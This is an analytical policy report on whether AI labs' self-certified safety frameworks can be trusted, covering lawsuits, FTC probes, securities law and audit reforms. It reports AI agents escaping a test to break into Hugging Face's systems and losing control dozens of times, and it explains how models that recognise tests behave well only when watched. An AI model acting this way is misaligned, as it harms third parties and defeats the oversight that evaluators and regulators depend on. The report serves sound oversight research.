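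OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. These were statements to the press, so they don't show which legal defenses OpenAI will use.

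| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models escaped a test and got into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI acknowledges it |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Bonta says OpenAI admitted this to his office |
| OpenAI disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly | Allegation |
| OpenAI's statements about its safeguards misled people | Allegation |
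| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | Allegation; OpenAI says it engaged constructively |
| OpenAI broke the law | No court has ruled |

The gap between 80 and 27 may matter. If the undisclosed incidents were like the break-in, OpenAI's public account was badly incomplete. But the total could include minor cases that OpenAI might reasonably have left out, such as an agent opening a website it shouldn't have. Bonta complains that OpenAI refused to provide the details that would settle this.

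Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum penalty under SB 53. If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers would make the theoretical maximum $2.5 billion per defendant.

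The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, along with court orders that change how the company works. Those orders may be the main reason to use the older laws, since SB 53 provides for penalties but not for orders to make testing safer.

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI promised. Bonta will have to show that the company's testing interfered with the public's rights, and OpenAI can argue that one contained break-in isn't that kind of harm. For the deception claim, "We test in secure environments" is specific enough to be false, but the state may have to show that laboratory practices mattered to people who use ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as writing emails.

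### The FTC and other deception cases

Other states had already sued OpenAI over its products. Florida was the first, on June 1, 2026, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). Florida accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of hiding ChatGPT's dangers from the public, including children. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the suit has ten counts and seeks, among other remedies, up to $10,000 per violation under Florida's deceptive practices law. By November, at least eight states had sued over chatbot harms. These cases mostly concern what ChatGPT told its users, so they will test safety frameworks only indirectly.

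In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The FTC has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

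The FTC's March 2026 settlement with the dating site OkCupid suggests what a deception case might achieve. The agency alleged that in 2014 OkCupid gave an outside company access to nearly three million users' photos, along with other personal data, although its privacy policy had led users to expect otherwise. The settlement bars OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, from misrepresenting how they collect, use and share personal data, but it imposed no fine.

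The order came almost twelve years after the conduct and requires little more than the 2010 order against Directors Desk. An AI company under a similar order would have to describe its safety practices truthfully or risk fines, but it wouldn't have to improve them. The FTC would need a broader case, like those against Google and Facebook, to demand more.

### What going public adds

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. In a public offering, a company gives investors a registration statement describing its business and risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if, when the statement took effect, it contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

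This gives some outsiders a strong financial reason to check safety claims. Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $100, and the price falls to $70 after the company is found not to have run the safety tests it described. Buyers could claim up to $3 billion, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. The maximum SB 53 penalty for the same falsehood would be $1 million.

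Boeing's experience shows that safety statements can matter to investors. In 2022 the company paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX after the crashes. The agency alleged that Boeing had assured the public the aircraft was safe while knowing that its MCAS flight-control software posed a continuing safety problem. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

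But securities law protects people who lose money on shares, so a safety failure that doesn't affect the share price gives them no claim. A vague statement such as "safety is at the heart of what we do" is also unlikely to support a case. A promise about the future is false only in limited circumstances, for example if the company never intended to keep it. Anthropic could therefore state truthfully that its policy is to pause under certain conditions, change the policy a year later and face no liability for the original statement. It would be more likely to be liable if it kept describing the old policy as current.

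In registration statements, companies also have an incentive to describe everything that could go wrong. Axios reports that Anthropic warned of significant costs from the FTC's inquiry and possible changes to how it designs its models. Warnings like this protect the company in court, but the public can also learn more from them than from its marketing.

Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* explains that a trust elects most of Anthropic's board and the co-founders control the vote on almost everything else. So shareholders who think the company has misdescribed its safeguards will find it much easier to sue than to replace the directors.

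### The federal bills and the fight over state laws

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
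| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, which would be liable for harm their models do to third parties by unintended actions |

The MONITOR Act would replace self-certification with licensing. Under the SAFE AI Act, Hugging Face might not need to identify a broken promise before claiming compensation for a break-in. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and only one Republican had backed it.

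None of the three would override stronger state laws, but the Trump administration has tried to weaken those laws by other means. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal SB 53, so the administration would have to persuade a court or Congress to block it. The Senate had already voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

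SB 53 also has a less noticed exception for cases where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The exception makes sense for secret military work, but an agency friendly to a company could in principle write a contract that releases the company from a state duty.

Companies may challenge disclosure laws in court. The law professor Sokhansanj describes xAI's federal suit against a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that it forces the company to give away trade secrets. Companies could make the same arguments against a duty to publish a safety framework, but the arguments would probably be weaker because SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets and most large developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

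### Whether penalties lead companies to promise less

If a company can be punished for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. The European Commission raised this worry about Safe Harbor in 2004, and it applies more strongly to SB 53, under which a company writes the rules the state enforces against it.

Some events of 2026 fit the objection. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But it blamed competition and the lack of effective regulation, and nobody has shown that fear of the new law played a part. OpenAI's behavior fits the objection somewhat better. Three months after the Midas Project cited the *Preparedness Framework* against it, OpenAI published a second document for legal purposes and said the first also covered practices that the law doesn't require. A company could use such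 an arrangement to prevent courts from enforcing its more demanding promises. But OpenAI also had to satisfy European rules, and that was reason enough to publish a new document.

The arrangement might not work, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A court could decide that the *Preparedness Framework* qualifies as one, whatever OpenAI intended.

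The penalty itself is too small to explain much of a retreat. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of breaking a certain promise in a given year, and the state would bring a case half the time and win the full $1 million:

20% × 50% × $1 million = $100,000

A promise that helps win even one large corporate customer is worth leaving on a company's website. A securities suit for billions would outweigh that benefit, so companies about to go public have the most reason to word their promises cautiously.

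It would also be useful for companies to scale back some of their promises. A company that promises ten tests but runs six misleads everyone who relies on the other four. If it promised only the six, customers and governments could see what is missing.

Companies may make vague promises instead of modest ones, because a vague promise sounds as good as a strong one and is nearly impossible to break. California and the EU name the topics that a framework must cover, which stops companies from saying nothing about those topics but not from being vague. New York's financial regulator could do more with its power to write rules, for example by requiring companies to state which tests they will run, on which models and by what date.

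## Which weaknesses of self-certification carry over to AI pledges

AI safety frameworks lack several things that even the weaker privacy schemes had, such as an official register and a standard written by someone other than the company. The table compares the frameworks with the older schemes.

| Scheme | Precise standard | Register and renewal | Routine checks | Who checks | Penalty for a first breach | How failures came to light |
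|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | Partly | Public register, yearly renewal | Paperwork | Government | Usually none | Outsiders compared websites with the register |
| Privacy Shield | Partly | Public register, yearly renewal | Paperwork, with random spot checks from 2019 | Government | Usually none | Official searches and a German regulator |
| TRUSTe seal | Partly | Member list, yearly recheck | Some skipped | A firm the websites paid | Loss of the seal | An academic's study and an FTC case |
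| CE marking | Often | Neither, for most products | Targeted inspections | Government | Withdrawal or recall | Inspections and laboratory tests |
| ENERGY STAR before 2011 | Yes | Public list of products | Tests of some popular products | Government | Possible prosecution for false statements | A covert test |
| US car safety | Yes | Neither | Tests of cars bought from dealers | Laboratories the government hires | Recall and fines | Tests, crashes and complaints |
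| US car emissions | Yes | EPA certificate | A laboratory test known in advance | The maker, then the EPA | Fines and prosecution | Outside researchers' road tests |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Partly | FAA approval of the design | Reviews of the design | Mostly Boeing employees | Loss of delegated powers | Two crashes |
| AI pledges to governments | No | List of signers, no renewal | None | Nobody | None | Journalists and nonprofits |
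| AI frameworks under California's SB 53 | No, the company writes its own | No register, yearly review | None required | The company, sometimes with invited outsiders | Up to $1 million | Watchdogs, a hacked company and the developers' own disclosures |

Outsiders exposed many of these failures, often with methods the authorities could have used. Chris Connolly audited Safe Harbor with only a web browser, and the researchers who caught Volkswagen put measuring equipment in ordinary cars.

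But a list of well-known failures can't show how often self-regulation works, because companies that keep their promises rarely make the news. Better evidence comes from studies that compare companies inside a scheme with similar companies outside it.

### The chemical industry's code

Several such studies examine Responsible Care, a code of conduct that closely resembles AI safety frameworks. The main US chemical trade association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for reducing pollution and assessed its own progress every year. Its chief executive signed the result. The code required no outside verification, and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a member for falling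 short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used a federal database of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Big plants naturally emit more than small ones, so they scored each plant like this:

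relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the program. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models more slowly. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully reported progress it would have made without the program.

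The evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they improved no faster. The difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, though that comparison draws only on companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The study measured only emissions, so the code could have improved other things, such as worker safety.

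A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found a worse result. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution in the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing three to four years of progress. To separate the code's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used facts such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed. This method works only if early membership affected pollution solely through the code, which is hard to verify.

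### What outside certification added

From 2005 the association required members to have an outside body certify them. Many people now want the same reform for AI, but two studies found no clear benefit from it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared member and non-member plants, 821 in all, between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no effect on the number or severity of accidents. Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

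One plausible explanation is that the certifiers checked only companies' procedures, so a plant could pass with its emissions unchanged. King and Lenox point out that the code told companies which procedures to have, but not how much they could pollute.

Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, is more hopeful about self-regulation. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programs rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and need clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties. Impartial evaluation may well be necessary, but the two certification studies suggest it isn't enough.

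Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when industrial facilities that promise to regulate themselves follow through. Facilities that regulators watched closely were more likely to do so, while those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement. Regulators don't choose whom to watch at random, so closely watched facilities may differ from others in ways that also affect compliance.

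None of these studies is about AI, and a chemical plant's emissions are far easier to measure than a model's safety. Still, the studies are a reason to doubt that a safety framework changes a company's conduct much unless someone with power over the company is monitoring it.

### Outdated promises

Under the privacy schemes, companies often let a certification lapse but left the old claim on their websites. AI pledges can't lapse because they have no expiry date. A related problem is that AI companies rewrite their pledges when keeping them becomes burdensome. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it, and in 2026 it dropped its promise to pause.

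A rewritten promise misleads people less than an expired certificate, as long as they hear about the change, but they may not. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House pledges, they found that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury important ones several layers deep.

Test results also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, warns that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. By contrast, a Safe Harbor company's privacy practices could presumably stay the same for years.

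### Checks of paperwork instead of conduct

The evidence for released models differs from the evidence for what happens inside companies, because outsiders can test a released model directly, much as an inspector can buy a toaster and test it. The UK AI Security Institute did this when it confirmed OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. In this respect, AI companies face better checks than Safe Harbor members did.

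The weakness carries over almost unchanged to the companies' internal practices. Most published assessments of whether companies keep their pledges compare one public document with another. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access any customer has. Even evaluators with special access rarely had it for more than a few weeks, and often had it for only days. They mostly tested what models could do, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. METR's 2026 review of how OpenAI monitored its own agents is an encouraging exception.

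Even a direct test can mislead if the model recognizes it, a limitation that OpenAI acknowledged for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The testers would see misbehavior in only 1% of their tests:

10% × (100% − 90%) = 1%

They could correct this figure only if they knew how often the model recognized a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test, but an AI model might learn to detect tests without anyone at the company intending it. An honest developer could therefore publish a falsely reassuring result without knowing it.

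### Reliance on complaints

AI pledges show the same weakness as the privacy schemes, but in a milder form. Safe Harbor received almost no useful complaints in its first decade, whereas watchdogs and journalists noticed apparent lapses by OpenAI and Google within weeks.

These complaints concerned documents that a company had published or failed to publish. Outsiders are much less able to notice what happens inside a company. Insiders had to reveal that OpenAI's superalignment team was short of computing power, and OpenAI itself allegedly learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the victim. If an AI system did similar damage without an obvious victim, there might be no complaint.

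### Paid and dependent checkers

TRUSTe earned money from the websites it judged. AI evaluators also earn money from the companies they judge, although philanthropists pay for some of their work. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators also depend on companies' goodwill for access to the next model. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may lose that access. Companies can also influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish.

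This dependence is well documented, but it is less clear whether it has biased any findings. There is no known AI equivalent of TRUSTe's skipped rechecks, and METR published unflattering findings about OpenAI's monitoring after OpenAI gave it access. But if an evaluator softened its conclusions to keep a company's goodwill, outsiders would probably never know.

### Small penalties and the gain from early release

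The evidence on penalties is clearest for SB 53, because the sums are so small. Take an invented company with $2 billion in annual revenue that expects a new model to earn $5 million in profit a week. It has promised to run a safety test that takes four weeks, so it gains $20 million by skipping the test. Suppose there is a 25% chance that California finds out and wins the maximum penalty for one violation:

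25% × $1 million = $250,000

The company gains 80 times as much as it can expect to lose. Even if it were certain to be caught, the penalty would equal only about a day and a half of profit from the model. If a court counted each of the 28 days as a separate violation, the expected penalty would rise to $7 million, which is still too low to deter the company.

The EU can fine the same company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which comes to $60 million. With a 25% chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine is $15 million, nearly enough to cancel the gain. But a first fine could be far below the maximum.

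Other losses may matter more. If the scandal also cost the company $200 million in lost customers and lawsuits, the expected loss would rise by $50 million, and the company should run the test. Most of the deterrence in this example comes from customers and investors. But customers mostly care about their own risks. If skipping the test created a one in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster, the expected harm would be $10 million, and much of it could fall on people who had never used the model.

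### How AI differs from the older schemes

AI pledges are easier to police because few companies have made them. Privacy Shield's pace of 30 spot checks a month would be enough to check all twenty signers of the Seoul commitments every month. Frontier developers also get far more attention from journalists, researchers and investors than a small company with a lapsed privacy certificate does.

The nuclear industry shows that a small group of companies can sometimes regulate itself well. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at American plants. The institute had few members, and government regulation limited competition between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could punish companies that didn't cooperate.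 The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI companies are similarly few, but they compete fiercely and no US regulator has comparable power over them.

AI pledges are also harder to enforce because AI companies choose their own thresholds and can change them, whereas a toaster manufacturer can't change the rules on electric shocks. Brundage and colleagues note that outside evaluators rarely verify specific claims, partly because companies haven't made claims specific enough to verify.

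The science of measuring AI models is also unsettled. According to the same proposal, evaluators use different methods and passing criteria, and small changes in how they run a test can substantially change the results. Even a competent test may not reveal the worst a model can do. A careful, unbiased auditor can therefore still reach the wrong conclusion.

The most important difference is how much harm a failure could do. NIST's guidance favors self-declaration where failures do little harm, penalties are suitable or officials can remove bad products from sale. A model that could help someone attack a power grid clearly fails the first condition, and SB 53's penalties are too small to meet the second comfortably. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall a stolen copy. The usual case for self-certification is therefore weak for the most dangerous capabilities,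 even if AI companies are more honest than the average Safe Harbor member.

### A public register with dated renewal

A government could publish a register of each company's current commitments, past versions and the evidence that it has kept them. Safe Harbor's register contained many errors, but it let Connolly check the whole scheme. A register for AI would cost little because few companies are involved, and it would stop a promise from disappearing when a company reorganizes its website.

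Companies could also be required to confirm their commitments by a fixed date. Privacy Shield's reminders and warning letters got many companies to finish their renewals or withdraw, which suggests that simple deadlines work. But yearly renewal would be too slow for test results. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings expire automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding about a model's safeguards could expire when the company gives the model new tools.

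A register and yearly renewal don't show what a company does. Safe Harbor had both, and its members' conduct still went almost unexamined.

### Random and covert checks

Checks that a company can't predict have one of the best records of any remedy, as Privacy Shield's spot checks and GAO's fake ENERGY STAR applicants showed.

Testers could do something similar with AI companies. These companies promise to detect customers who misuse their models, including those who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Brundage and colleagues point out that a test of such defenses is less useful if the company gives the testers special treatment. A covert tester could open ordinary accounts and see how long the company takes to notice.

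Covert testing would often break the company's terms of use, so the testers would need legal protection, which the proposal recommends for good-faith researchers who follow established practices. Covert tests also can't reveal much about training or internal use. To check those, inspectors would need the right to choose a training run or a safety decision at random and examine the records.

### Auditors that the company does not choose

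The best evidence for changing who hires the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors had to requalify every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid them, and a plant could often buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements.

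Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund.
- They had a technical agency repeat a random sample of the measurements without warning.
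- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The changes cut such false reports by 80%, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from choosing better auditors.

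The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show whether assigning auditors would work without the surprise checks. It also relied on pollution readings that a second team could repeat. Two honest AI auditors might disagree about whether safeguards are sufficient, which would make it harder to reward accuracy. The result is still much better evidence than the general observation that conflicts of interest are bad. The Gujarat auditors also measured the pollution itself, which suggests why certification may have done so little for Responsible Care.

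### The proposals for frontier AI audits

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine a company's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as its models. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more confidential information and a wider view of the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Several members of the group work for organizations that assess AI models, so they may have an interest in more auditing.

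*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews. These would fill a gap, but the experience of Responsible Care suggests that they could achieve little if the framework is lax, because an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had followed a framework that let it release almost anything.

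Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always cost something, and that careful companies will be at a disadvantage if only they pay. This is an argument for making audits compulsory for all large developers. They should be able to afford this, since even a $5 million audit would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large. A shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Specialized organizations employ only a few hundred people worldwide to assess frontier AI safety, by the proposal's estimate, so a sudden requirement for deep audits could produce many superficial ones. The EU's code already requires outside evaluation but makes allowance for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

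Companies also worry about secrecy, with some reason. An auditor who learns how a company protects its model weights could leak that information or become a target for spies. The proposal would let a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements, and publish a redacted report. METR has already reviewed an unredacted safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to keep the evidence from all outsiders, though it does justify limiting who sees it.

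The proposal is least definite about who should pay. It lists insurers, a fund run by regulators and a levy on the industry, but recommends none because the evidence is limited. The Gujarat experiment supports a central fund. There are so few developers that a regulator could collect a levy and assign each company an auditor from an approved list, though it would need to make sure the auditor understood the company's systems.

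### Protected whistleblowers

An auditor with a few weeks inside a company will miss things that its employees know. Boeing's authorized representatives apparently kept what they knew about MCAS from the FAA. Legal protection might have helped, but it cannot make employees recognize a risk, and some of the representatives may not have realized how dangerous the system was.

There is little direct evidence about whether whistleblower laws improve AI safety, and SB 53's protections are too new to judge. Their most obvious gap is that they don't cover employees who talk to outside evaluators, which would be easy to fix. If states begin to require audits, employees will need protection when they answer auditors' questions.
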